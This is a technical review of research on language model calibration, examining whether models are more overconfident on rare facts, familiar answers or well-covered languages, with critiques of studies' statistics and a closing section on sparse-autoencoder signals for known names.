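| Language | Accuracy before | ECE before | Accuracy after | ECE after | Estimated confidence after |
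|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55% | 0.02 | 57% | 0.16 | 73% |
| Ukrainian | 40% | 0.03 | 43% | 0.20 | 63% |
| Bengali | 32% | 0.06 | 34% | 0.17 | 51% |
| Yoruba | 28% | 0.06 | 30% | 0.11 | 41% |

Before tuning, expected calibration error (ECE) rose as accuracy fell, and all three base models were better calibrated in English than in Yoruba. After tuning, all nine models were worse calibrated in English than in Yoruba. Of all the language comparisons, this one best supports the claim that models are more overconfident where they have more training data. But ECE was highest in Ukrainian, which has less training text than English and more than Yoruba, so overconfidence does not simply rise with the amount of text.

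Entropy, which measures how evenly the models spread their probability over the four options, helps to explain the reversal. Its maximum is 2 bits, when all four options are equally likely. Tuning made the models more decisive in both languages, but it lowered entropy more in English (from 1.43 to 0.85 bits) than in Yoruba (from 1.85 to 1.55 bits).

English had more text in the original training and was much closer to the language of the tuning examples, which included no Yoruba. Either difference could have made confidence rise more in English. To separate them, researchers could tune the same base models only on Yoruba examples and see whether the reversal disappears. Huang and colleagues showed that the rise in confidence is largely avoidable with label smoothing, which trains models towards slightly less certain answers. It usually lowered ECE in both languages with little change in accuracy.

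Comparisons between languages support the rival prediction more than the original claim, but neither holds consistently. The rival prediction has the most support when models write their own answers, which is how most people use them. In multiple-choice tests, Llama's confidence fell about as fast as its accuracy, and the tuned models were more overconfident in English than in Yoruba. Apart from GPT-3.5 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, these tests used open models with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models trained on more languages may have smaller gaps.

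## Does seeing a fact rarely in training cause miscalibration?

Every subject and language includes both facts that appear thousands of times in the training text and facts that appear once, so researchers have to compare individual facts or inputs to find out whether rarity itself harms calibration. These comparisons show that rarity makes models less accurate and more likely to write falsehoods. The evidence that it makes models overconfident in their answers is much weaker, partly because the most relevant experiment measured a different kind of calibration.

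### Atypical inputs and rare classes

The early evidence comes mostly from image classifiers. In 2023, Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Confidence*, measured how atypical an input is, meaning how poorly the training data represents it. For an input $x$ and possible classes $y$, they define

$$\text{atypicality}(x)=-\max_{y}\,\log P(x\mid y)$$

A picture of a dog is atypical if it looks unlike the training examples of every class, including dogs. The atypicality of a class is $-\log P(y)$, so a class with few training examples has high atypicality.

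Researchers tested an image classifier on ordinary photographs and on unusual depictions, such as an origami hog, and grouped its predictions by confidence and by how typical each image was. Where its confidence was between 66% and 94%, it was overconfident by 4 percentage points on the most typical fifth of images and by 35 on the least typical fifth. Above 94% confidence, it was overconfident by 3 points on the most typical fifth and by 15 on the least typical.

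Comparing images with similar confidence avoids the ceiling on overconfidence, but it doesn't rule out noise. Atypical images are harder, so 90% confidence in one of them is more likely to be too high by chance than 90% confidence in a typical image.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on unbalanced data were more overconfident on rare classes, because they mistook rare things for common ones. Grouping results by the true class can produce this pattern even when a classifier is calibrated. Suppose 90% of a set of blurry photographs show dogs and the rest show wolves, and a calibrated classifier labels them all as dogs with 90% confidence. When the photographs are grouped by the true animal, the classifier is underconfident by 10 points on dogs, which it always gets right, and overconfident by 90 points on wolves, which it always gets wrong.

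Two of the tests used text, one with RoBERTa, a text classifier, and the other with Alpaca-7B, a small language model that sorted film reviews, news articles and questions into categories. For Alpaca, atypicality was the negative log probability of the prompt. On film reviews, accuracy fell and ECE rose as prompts became less typical. But negative log probability also grows with a prompt's length, and judging whether a review is favourable doesn't require knowing rare facts, so the result is more about unusual wording than rarely seen facts.

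Later results for language models are less consistent. In the reading test that Zhou and colleagues used, Llama had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in Lao than in German. The better models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested were underconfident about facts that nobody could have known without being there.

### Why calibrated models write falsehoods

The best-known theoretical result about rare facts is a theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It concerns arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from other facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

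The setting is deliberately favourable to the model. Its training text consists of $n$ documents drawn at random from a fixed source. Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and every statement is true. The model then writes new statements without a prompt.

The argument starts by estimating how much the training text leaves out. Imagine removing one statement at random. It will be missing from the remaining text only if it appeared exactly once. The share of once-seen facts therefore estimates the chance that the next statement from the source will be new:

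$$M=\frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{n}$$

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which statisticians have used since 1953.

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it writes with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the source. If the source produces new statements 20% of the time, a calibrated model must also produce them about 20% of the time.

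But the model can't tell which new statements are true. The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. There is one true account of a stranger's lunch and an enormous number of false ones, so almost everything new that the model writes will be false. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{falsehood rate}\ \ge\ M-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

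where there are at most $e^{-s}$ facts for every falsehood. The last two terms are usually small.

Suppose the training text contains a million statements about lunches. Of these, 200,000 appear once, and the other 800,000 are 100,000 facts stated eight times each. $M$ is then 0.20. If there are a million falsehoods for every fact and $\delta$ is 0.01, the last two terms total less than 0.01, so a perfectly calibrated model must write falsehoods at least 19% of the time.

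A model that only repeated its training statements would never write a falsehood. But because it would never write anything new, it would be miscalibrated by about 0.20, which would lower the bound to zero. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much improved. They describe a model that spreads a total probability of $M$ evenly over all unseen statements and the rest evenly over all seen facts. It is nearly calibrated and writes falsehoods at a rate no higher than $M$.

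The theorem doesn't explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala point out that most books and articles appear in the training text several times, since people publish them to be noticed. Rarity therefore doesn't force a model to invent references, and the model's limited capacity may be a better explanation.

The title also makes calibration sound more harmful than it is. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under similar assumptions, falsehoods come from giving probability to statements outside the training data, whether or not the model is calibrated. Calibration matters because it forces a model to give such statements probability when much of the source is missing from its training text. A badly calibrated model that writes new statements will also write falsehoods, and more training data alone cannot eliminate them.

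### Prompts and "I don't know"

People mostly use chatbots by asking questions, which the original theorem left out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". They also connected writing with a simpler task, in which a model classifies statements as valid or invalid. Half the statements are valid ones from the source and half are random errors. Apart from small terms and a calibration term,

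$$\text{error rate when writing}\ \ge\ 2\times\text{error rate when classifying}$$

Birthdays illustrate where the factor of 2 comes from. If a model doesn't know 20% of the birthdays, it has no basis for accepting the true statements about them. Half of all the statements are true, so rejecting the ones about unknown birthdays misclassifies 10% of the total. Doubling that gives 20%, which matches the original result. For questions, the relevant quantity is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

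The new version also requires less calibration than the old one. It compares how often the model and the source produce responses to which the model assigns a probability above a single threshold, one divided by the number of possible wrong responses. Kalai and colleagues show that if these frequencies differ, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce its training loss. The difference should therefore be small for a well-trained base model.

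A model could still avoid falsehoods after further training. For example, a system could look up a fixed list of questions in a database and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would avoid errors by being miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, accept that models trained to avoid falsehoods should be poorly calibrated.

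### Calibration of text and calibration of answers

In the theorem, calibration compares how often a model writes something with how often the source does. The theorem's conclusion sounds strange only if calibration means that a model's confidence in its answers matches their accuracy. A model can be well calibrated in one sense and poorly calibrated in the other.

Suppose three models each receive 100 questions about birthdays. All three have learned 80 of the dates and have no information about the other 20. The training text always gives a date.

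| What the model does with the 20 unknown birthdays | Wrong answers | Calibration of text | Calibration of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a date at random and states 1/365 confidence | About 20 | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Picks a date at random and states 90% confidence | About 20 | Calibrated | Overconfident by 18 points overall |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | Miscalibrated by 0.20 | Calibrated on the 80 it answers |

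The first two models produce the same dates with the same probabilities, so the theorem requires both to make about 20 errors. It doesn't limit the confidence they state. In the lunch example, a model could spread its 20% probability over hundreds of billions of falsehoods, each with a probability below one in a trillion. It would write many false statements without being especially confident in any of them.

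Kalai and colleagues, for example, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Each date looked confident by itself, but agreement between the samples was only 33%, the lowest possible with three.

The theorem therefore explains why accuracy is low on rarely seen facts, but it doesn't predict whether confidence falls faster or more slowly than accuracy.

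### Setting the frequency of facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared. They drew the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large:

$$f(x)=\frac{\gamma}{x^{\gamma+1}},\qquad x\ge 1$$

A low $\gamma$ gives many heavily repeated facts, and a high $\gamma$ gives mostly facts that appear once. The training data was sampled from the resulting collection, so the true distribution was known and miscalibration could be measured directly.

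The first models were bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each fact was a list of an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. After "drama", a bigram model may write the year of any drama it has seen, so it can easily produce a false list. Each model trained on 10,000 lists and then wrote 10,000 of its own.

In an experiment with a bigram model, the falsehood rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%. Miscalibration rose too. This is the most direct evidence that rarity causes miscalibration, because the experimenters set the frequencies themselves. It supports the rival prediction, but only for calibration of text, and a bigram model has no separate way to estimate whether a statement is true.

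They then made some facts less rare by adding an extra copy of about 6% of the training statements to a bigram model's counts. This halved the falsehood rate in some cases, although miscalibration rose. Copying every statement had no effect because the proportions stayed the same.

For a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. In one run with T5-Small, 27.65% of the biographies appeared only once in the training data. Two-thirds of the way through training, Miao and Kearns began repeating 5% of the examples ten times. Falsehoods fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. Accuracy on direct questions, such as a person's birthday, stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, but falsehoods were more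 common than with it.

Miao and Kearns think repetition works by concentrating probability on statements the model has learned well, so that it writes less often about things it has barely learned, where it can't distinguish facts from plausible falsehoods. This explanation is sensible, but the repeated examples were chosen at random. Miao and Kearns suspect that repeating the facts seen only once would work better.

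Repetition made the models both less calibrated and more truthful, so a high falsehood rate is not evidence of poor calibration, even as the theorem defines it. Studies that find more falsehoods about rare facts therefore can't settle whether models are more overconfident about those facts.

Miao and Kearns describe the models as overconfident on the facts they had seen most, but by this they mean that a model writes a statement more often than the source does. If a biography makes up one in 10,000 statements in the source and one in 1,000 in the model's output, the model is overconfident about it in this sense, even though the biography is true every time. Overconfidence in the usual sense requires wrong answers, so their description does not support the original claim.

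Miao and Kearns asked the fine-tuned models direct questions but recorded only whether the most likely completion was correct. Comparing that completion's probability with its accuracy, for facts seen once, twice or ten times, would have come much closer to showing whether seeing a fact rarely causes miscalibration.

### Recognising a fact before being able to recall it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested recall and recognition of facts separately. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. After each pass through the data, they checked whether the models could name the cure, accept the correct one and reject a wrong one.

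Models consistently learned to recognize a fact before they could recall it. With too little exposure, they could judge whether a proposed answer was correct at well above chance but could almost never produce the answer themselves. More exposure usually closed this gap. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

Confidence may not change linearly with a fact's rarity in training. If confidence depends on recognition, it could rise before accuracy does as facts become more common, which would make models most overconfident about facts of middling rarity. But recognition includes rejecting wrong answers, so it could also help a model identify its own errors.

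Some figures for GPT-5.4 help to weigh these possibilities. On basketball scores from around 2013, it recalled the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose it judged its own answers equally well. It would accept

$$0.5\times 0.80+0.5\times 0.12=0.46$$

or 46% of them, slightly fewer than the 50% that were right. A yes-or-no check of this kind would have an AUROC of 0.84. The model would be slightly underconfident despite the gap between recall and recognition. However, its own mistakes are probably harder to reject than wrong scores that someone else has supplied.

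The basketball scores were part of a wider comparison using real events from 2002 to 2024. Davidson and colleagues assumed high coverage for stock prices, medium coverage for basketball and low coverage for winning lottery numbers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash went through the same stages as the small models. They could neither recognise nor recall the rarest facts, could recognise but not recall more common ones, and could do both for the most common. The better covered the subject, the further back in time the models could do both. But coverage was assumed from the subject and the year, and the three kinds of number may also differ in how easy they are to guess.

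For facts that are rare in training, a model's tendency to accept statements as true becomes important to its calibration. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will be overconfident if it accepts most of them and underconfident if it rejects most of them. Smaller versions of the commercial models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest, refused most requests to recall poorly covered facts but was less cautious when judging statements about them.

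More exposure can also cause mistakes. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with an updated one, the fine-tuned models gave the new answer but often accepted the old one as well. Similarly, when tested on the weekly American song chart, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 rejected random songs from the top ten more often than songs that had held the position a week earlier or later. So a model can see a lot about a subject and still accept an answer that was true at another time. This gives some support to the original claim, but the experiment doesn't show that such mistakes outweigh the benefits of coverage.

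### From small experiments to large models

The order in which models learn to recognise and recall facts seems to carry over to large models, since Davidson and colleagues found it in both small and large ones. The benefit of repetition is less certain to carry over. In the two GPT-2 models that Miao and Kearns tested, repeating examples late in training increased falsehoods, and repeating them early reduced falsehoods by only 8% to 10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so its results are probably a better guide than T5's.

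In the experiments with invented facts, larger models generally learned from less exposure, so a large model may easily recall a rare fact that a small one barely recognises. Both experiments added the facts to models that were already trained, using short sentences that stated each fact plainly. On the web, a rare fact may appear once in the middle of a long document, or only in another language. Davidson and colleagues think the cleaner text in their experiment makes the gap between recall and recognition look smaller than it is in practice.

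Studies of real training text avoid some of these problems, but they have not tested how a fact's frequency relates to the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues, for example, linked their document counts for OLMo only to accuracy. The evidence therefore shows that rarity lowers accuracy, but not how it affects overconfidence in individual answers.

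## Why are wrong answers that name famous things held with more confidence?

When asked who directed an obscure film, a chatbot may wrongly name a famous director and give that name a high probability. Several studies link mistakes like this to familiarity. They partly support the claim that models are more confident in their wrong answers on well-covered topics, but the relevant factor in these studies is the familiarity of the answer rather than the training data's coverage of the topic. The link is also weaker than it appears from the studies' headline figures, and it almost disappears on multiple-choice questions.

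### Do wrong answers favour famous names?

Ni and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. Roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers named a more popular person or place than the correct answer. For the open models, the share was 44% to 64% on films and songs and 69% to 79% on birthplaces.

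The figures for films and songs are weak evidence of a preference for famous names. If a model picked a wrong director at random from the correct answers to other questions, that director would be more famous than the right one about half the time. The wrong directors ChatGPT named were mostly obscure, with a median of 5 Wikipedia language editions, compared with 21 for the correct directors.

The preference is much clearer for birthplaces. ChatGPT's 8,667 wrong answers named only about 1,150 different places, most of them well known. A big city is a sensible guess when the model has no information about a player, since more players come from Chicago than from any small town. The guess is a problem only if the model is too confident in it.

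Ni and colleagues also suggest that a model may name someone connected with the film, such as its producer. This seems uncommon in the open models. Only 5% to 10% of their wrong directors appeared with the film in more Wikipedia articles than the true director did. For four of the five models, the median wrong director shared no article with the film.

### Which kind of familiarity goes with confidence?

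Ni and colleagues compared confidence with three measures: the popularity of the question's subject, the popularity of the answer, and the co-occurrence of the two in Wikipedia articles. These measures overlap, so they used partial rank correlations. To test the answer's popularity, for example, they ranked the answers by popularity and by confidence, removed whatever the other two measures could predict from each ranking, and correlated what was left. Averaging their results across models, for wrong answers only, gives these figures:

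| Correlation with confidence | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence of subject and answer | 0.26 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Popularity of the answer | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Popularity of the question's subject | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

On films and songs, models were more confident in wrong names that often appeared with the film or song and, to a lesser extent, in famous names. The film or song's fame made little difference. On basketball, only the player's fame mattered. Ni and colleagues point out that almost all the cities were famous and that players and cities rarely appeared together, so the other two measures varied too little to explain much.

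The basketball column covers only three models, because the researchers left out the Qwen2.5 models, which got at most 8% of the birthplaces right. This omission doesn't explain the missing correlation with co-occurrence, because the same three models averaged 0.32 on films and 0.42 on songs.

Of the models tested, ChatGPT had the strongest correlation with co-occurrence, at 0.50 on films and 0.66 on songs, but it was slightly less confident in wrong directors who were more famous. Larger models did not rely less on co-occurrence. In the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation on films was 0.20 at 7 billion parameters and 0.23 at 32 billion.

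These correlations don't show that the models are miscalibrated, since even a calibrated model is more confident in some of its mistakes than in others. If fame inflates confidence, answers that name famous things should be right less often than other answers given with the same confidence. Ni and colleagues provide a rough check of this for the open models. They divided each model's answers into four groups by confidence and compared the right and wrong answers within each group.

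For questions about films, right answers appeared with the film in 10 to 16 more articles, on average, than wrong answers the models gave with similar confidence. So at a given level of confidence, answers that appeared with the film in fewer articles were more likely to be wrong. The models would have been better calibrated if their confidence had depended more on how many articles mentioned both the answer and the film. This favours the rival prediction, that overconfidence is worse where less text connects the question and the answer.

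Results were mixed on whether an answer's fame inflates a model's confidence in it. When Qwen2 7B was wrong about a film, it named more famous directors than when it was right with similar confidence. Llama 3 8B did the same except in its most confident group. The difference was 6 to 13 language editions, which is consistent with fame inflating confidence. But the larger Qwen2.5 models showed little difference, and on songs and birthplaces the right answers were usually more famous than the wrong ones.

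### Why the three subjects cannot be ranked by confident mistakes

Mean confidence in wrong answers was 78.0% on films, 77.5% on songs and 74.1% on basketball. The films were also the most popular question subjects and the basketball players the least, so this might look like a small effect of topic familiarity. But the figures leave out the right answers, and including them reverses the order. The first three rows of this table average the results for all six models on the full data:

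| | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53% | 31% | 13% |
| Mean confidence | 87% | 84% | 76% |
| Overconfidence | +34 points | +52 points | +63 points |
| ECE in balanced samples | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The last row comes from samples that Ni and colleagues balanced for their calibration tests. Whenever a model got fewer than 25% or more than 75% of a subject's questions right, they randomly dropped right or wrong answers, whichever were more common, until half of those left were right. This is reasonable for testing a method that sorts right answers from wrong ones, but it removes much of the difference in accuracy between subjects. ChatGPT got 94% of the films right with 99% confidence, so it was overconfident by about 4 points. It looks far more overconfident in a balanced sample, where half of its answers are wrong.

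Balancing should not greatly change the mean confidence in wrong answers, but that mean covers very different sets of questions for different models. ChatGPT got 6% of the film questions wrong, and Qwen2.5 7B got 79% wrong. The mean therefore can't show which subject makes models more confident in their mistakes.

In the full data, overconfidence was greatest on the basketball questions, which had the most obscure subjects and the most famous answers. This fits the idea that familiar answers cause overconfidence, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the models knew very few of the birthplaces.

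### What popularity adds to ordinary recalibration

Ni and colleagues emphasise that popularity data can correct overconfidence, but their comparison shows that most of the improvement they measured did not require it. With all three measures, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 76.5% to 25.4%, and ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

A small neural network, trained to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence alone, reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.052. Adding co-occurrence as an input reduced it only to 0.050. Isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts confidence values without reordering them, reduced ECE to 0.038 and lowered average confidence in wrong answers to 30.5%. The models were too confident in general, and lowering their confidence fixed most of the error.

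Adding co-occurrence to confidence improved discrimination, raising AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. The gain was similar without balancing the samples, although ECE rose slightly, from 0.031 to 0.041. When the researchers trained the network on one subject and tested it on another, AUROC rose only from 0.828 to 0.845, so part of what the network learned was probably specific to films, songs or birthplaces.

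### Changing the popularity of the wrong options

Ni and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. A more direct test would keep the question the same and change how famous the wrong answers are. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* with PopMCQ, a benchmark of 12,210 four-option questions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong candidates for each question, and the researchers scored their popularity by Wikipedia page views. One version of each question used random candidates as the wrong options. Another, which they call the popular trap, used the three most popular candidates, all more popular than the correct answer. A reverse version used candidates less popular than the correct answer.

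The study tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main results come from DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. In the popular trap, the model chose popular wrong options 66% of the time, and the correlation between correctness and the chosen option's popularity was −0.89.

Most of that correlation comes from the design. The correct answer in the trap is always the least popular option, so choosing anything more popular is always wrong. Suppose a model guesses at random among options ranked from 1, the least popular, to 4. If $x$ is the rank of its choice and $y$ is 1 when the choice is correct, then

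$$r=\frac{E[xy]-E[x]\,E[y]}{\text{sd}(x)\,\text{sd}(y)}=\frac{0.25-2.5\times 0.25}{1.118\times 0.433}\approx-0.77$$

The random guesser has no preference for popular options, yet its correlation is not far from the −0.86 that the 22 models averaged on MuSiQue. If the three wrong options were about equally popular, its correlation would approach −1.

Another striking figure has the same problem. The researchers tested five models on questions the models had already answered correctly without seeing any options. In the trap, 99.8% of the models' wrong answers to these questions were more popular than the correct answer, but the design should make that figure 100%.

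The 66% figure looks like better evidence. Abdallah and colleagues count a choice as popular if it is one of the two most popular options. DeepSeek-V2-Lite got 31% of the questions right, so if its mistakes had fallen evenly on the three wrong options, it would have made a popular choice

$$(1-0.31)\times\tfrac{2}{3}=0.46$$

or 46% of the time. The reported 66% implies that 96% of its mistakes went to the two most popular options and almost none to the third.

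But the detailed results make this hard to believe. The share was between 93% and 96% for all 22 models, including Falcon 7B, whose 26% accuracy was barely better than chance. When the wrong options were random, Falcon chose one of the two most popular options 48% of the time, which shows no preference for them. The software may have counted nearly every wrong option in the trap as popular. If so, 66% is about what we would expect if mistakes were spread evenly.

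The results for questions that models had answered without options also suggest a weaker preference. Four of the five models chose one of the two most popular options in 64% to 71% of their mistakes, close to the two-thirds expected by chance. Gemma 2 9B did so in 88%.

Accuracy is a simpler measure, because the design does not determine it. If famous wrong options attract models, accuracy should fall in the trap, but it rose slightly. Averaged over the 22 open models and all the question sets, it was 42.5% with random wrong options, 43.8% in the trap and 43.3% in the reverse version. The comparison with the reverse version is imperfect, because that version used random options when there were too few unpopular ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous option can be easy to rule out if it has little to do with the question. This might hide some attraction to famous names.

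The commercial models, tested only on MuSiQue, did lose accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% with random options to 58.7% in the trap, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%, and OpenAI's o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. On the same questions, the open models' average rose from 35% to 37%. The drops are the paper's best evidence that models are more likely to choose a wrong answer when it names something famous, and with 874 questions they are unlikely to be due to chance.

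However, some of the commercial results are impossible as defined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supposedly got 58.7% of the trap questions right and chose one of the two most popular options 50.5% of the time. The correct answer is never one of those two, so the figures cannot add up to more than 100%, yet they add up to 109.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 107.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Until someone repeats the test, its accuracy figures deserve caution too.

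### Confidence when there are options to choose from

Abdallah and colleagues also report that confidence stays high for popular choices while accuracy falls sharply. In the trap, the open models had a mean confidence of 52% in their most popular choices and got only 3.5% of them right. For their least popular choices, mean confidence was 53% and accuracy was 46%. The drop in accuracy is again mostly a result of the design, which makes almost any very popular choice wrong. The models were about as confident in famous options as in obscure ones.

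When the wrong options were random, so the design didn't force the result, the correlation between confidence and the popularity of the chosen option ranged from −0.03 to 0.10 across the models on MuSiQue. On EntityQuestions, the largest question set, it was slightly negative for most models. These figures include both right and wrong answers, and they measure confidence as the probability of an option letter, not of a name. Models may produce famous names more easily than obscure ones, whereas the letters A to D are equally familiar whatever they stand for. That could explain why Ni and colleagues found a link on films and songs.

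PopDebias, the proposed correction, reduces the probability of popular options. It raised average accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%. But the correct answer there is always the least popular option, so a rule that ignored the question and chose that option would score 100%. When the wrong options were random, the correction added only 7 points, partly because most of the correct answers were obscure. These gains therefore don't show that popularity caused the original mistakes.

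### Confident mistakes about facts the model knows

A model may name a famous wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. Two related studies, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), looked for confident mistakes that ignorance cannot explain. Both counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked the same question after a different introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project.

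In *HACK*, three open models gave wrong answers about 4% to 14% of the facts they had learned when the prompt had a new introduction. Llama 3.1 8B had consistently given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate. To check that the models had learned these facts, the researchers shifted the models' internal activity towards the pattern that accompanies correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the mistakes about learned facts, compared with 5% to 7% of the mistakes about facts the models had not learned.

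Between 9% and 43% of the mistakes about known facts were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of confidence. Given the error rates, confident mistakes affected at most about 6% of known facts. A mistake could count as confident even at a fairly low level of confidence, because the researchers set the threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. In one test of Mistral 7B, that threshold was only 50%. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral is a stronger example of confident mistakes, since about a fifth of its mistakes had a confidence of at least 90%.

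Some questions reliably produce these confident mistakes, even though the model can answer them. On one set of questions, the confident mistakes that a model made after two different introductions overlapped by 26% to 41%, compared with only 5% to 14% for random samples of its mistakes.

The studies examined knowledge and confidence, not popularity, so they don't show that the wrong answers were famous. One result is slight evidence against fame as the main cause. Among facts that two models both knew, the ones they got wrong overlapped by only 9% to 16%. If famous alternatives usually caused the errors, models trained on similar web text would probably fail on more of the same questions.

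### How a common fact can displace a rare one

In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a mechanism that could produce both wrong answers that name famous things and high confidence in those answers. A question often combines several conditions, and a model may give too little weight to the less common ones. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, for example, a model might name Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" overshadows "singer". This can happen even if every sentence in the training data is true.

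To test the idea, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on invented sequences. Each pair of facts shared most of its wording but had a different distinguishing word and a different answer. The researchers made one fact 2 to 100 times as common as the other and measured how often the common answer replaced the rare one. They divided this rate by how often the model recalled the common fact correctly. If $P$ is how many times as common the first fact is, the resulting error rate $R$ follows

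$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as many errors as going from 10:1 to 50:1. Errors also increased when the shared wording was longer relative to the distinguishing word, and when the model was larger.

The experiment changed the frequencies directly, so it is much better evidence of cause than the correlations in Wikipedia data. But it measured errors, not whether confidence matched accuracy. A simple extension shows what might happen to confidence. Suppose a model ignores the distinguishing word completely and gives each answer the probability it has in the training data. Its confidence in the common answer is then

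$$c=\frac{P}{P+1}$$

which is 67% at a ratio of 2:1, 91% at 10:1 and 99% at 100:1. If people ask about the two facts in the same proportion, the model is calibrated overall but always wrong about the rare fact, like the classifier that labelled every blurry photograph as a dog.

So the model is overconfident about the rare fact, even though its wrong answer and high confidence come from the common one. Real models do not completely ignore distinguishing words, so the effect should usually be smaller than in this example.

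The popularity of the question's subject also affects what kind of mistake a model makes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that draw on something the model has really learned about the subject from those that do not. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* divides the subjects into three groups by popularity and gives these results for the two extremes:

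| | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong answers built on a real association | 1% | 14% |
| Other wrong answers | 94% | 34% |

Models made half as many mistakes about the most popular subjects, but 29% of those mistakes drew on a real association, compared with about 1% for the least popular. A user who asks mostly about well-known things will therefore see fewer errors, but more of them will be hard to tell from correct answers.

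Displacement can't explain every confident mistake. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence and reports where the correct answer's first token ranked among all the tokens the model could have produced. On common facts from TriviaQA, that token ranked below the top 100 in fewer than 8.3% of cases, so the correct answer was usually still a candidate. On obscure facts from PopQA, it ranked below the top 100 in 19% to 35% of cases. In many of those cases, the model may have had no correct fact to displace.

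## What inside a model connects recognising a name with claiming to know the answer?

When a chatbot names the wrong director for an obscure film, popularity and co-occurrence may help to explain which name it gives, but not why it gives a name instead of saying that it doesn't know. Researchers have found signals inside several models that reflect whether a name is familiar and partly control whether the model answers or declines. These signals respond to the name and not to the fact in question, so a model may recognise a famous person and answer a question about them without knowing the answer.

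### Signals for known and unknown names

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates from layer to layer. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is the model's list, $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary and $a_j$ is how strongly that direction is active. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce $x$ with as few active directions as possible, and people can often name what activates each one. Researchers test what a direction does by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to $x$ while the model runs.

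Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for several attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none, and they dropped the names in between. Then they scored each direction by

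$$s_j=\text{share of known names that activate it}-\text{share of unknown names that activate it}$$

and used the reverse difference to find directions for unknown names. They chose the directions that worked best across all four types of name. In the smaller model, "Yellow Submarine" activates the known-name direction, while a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" activates the unknown-name direction, as does the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

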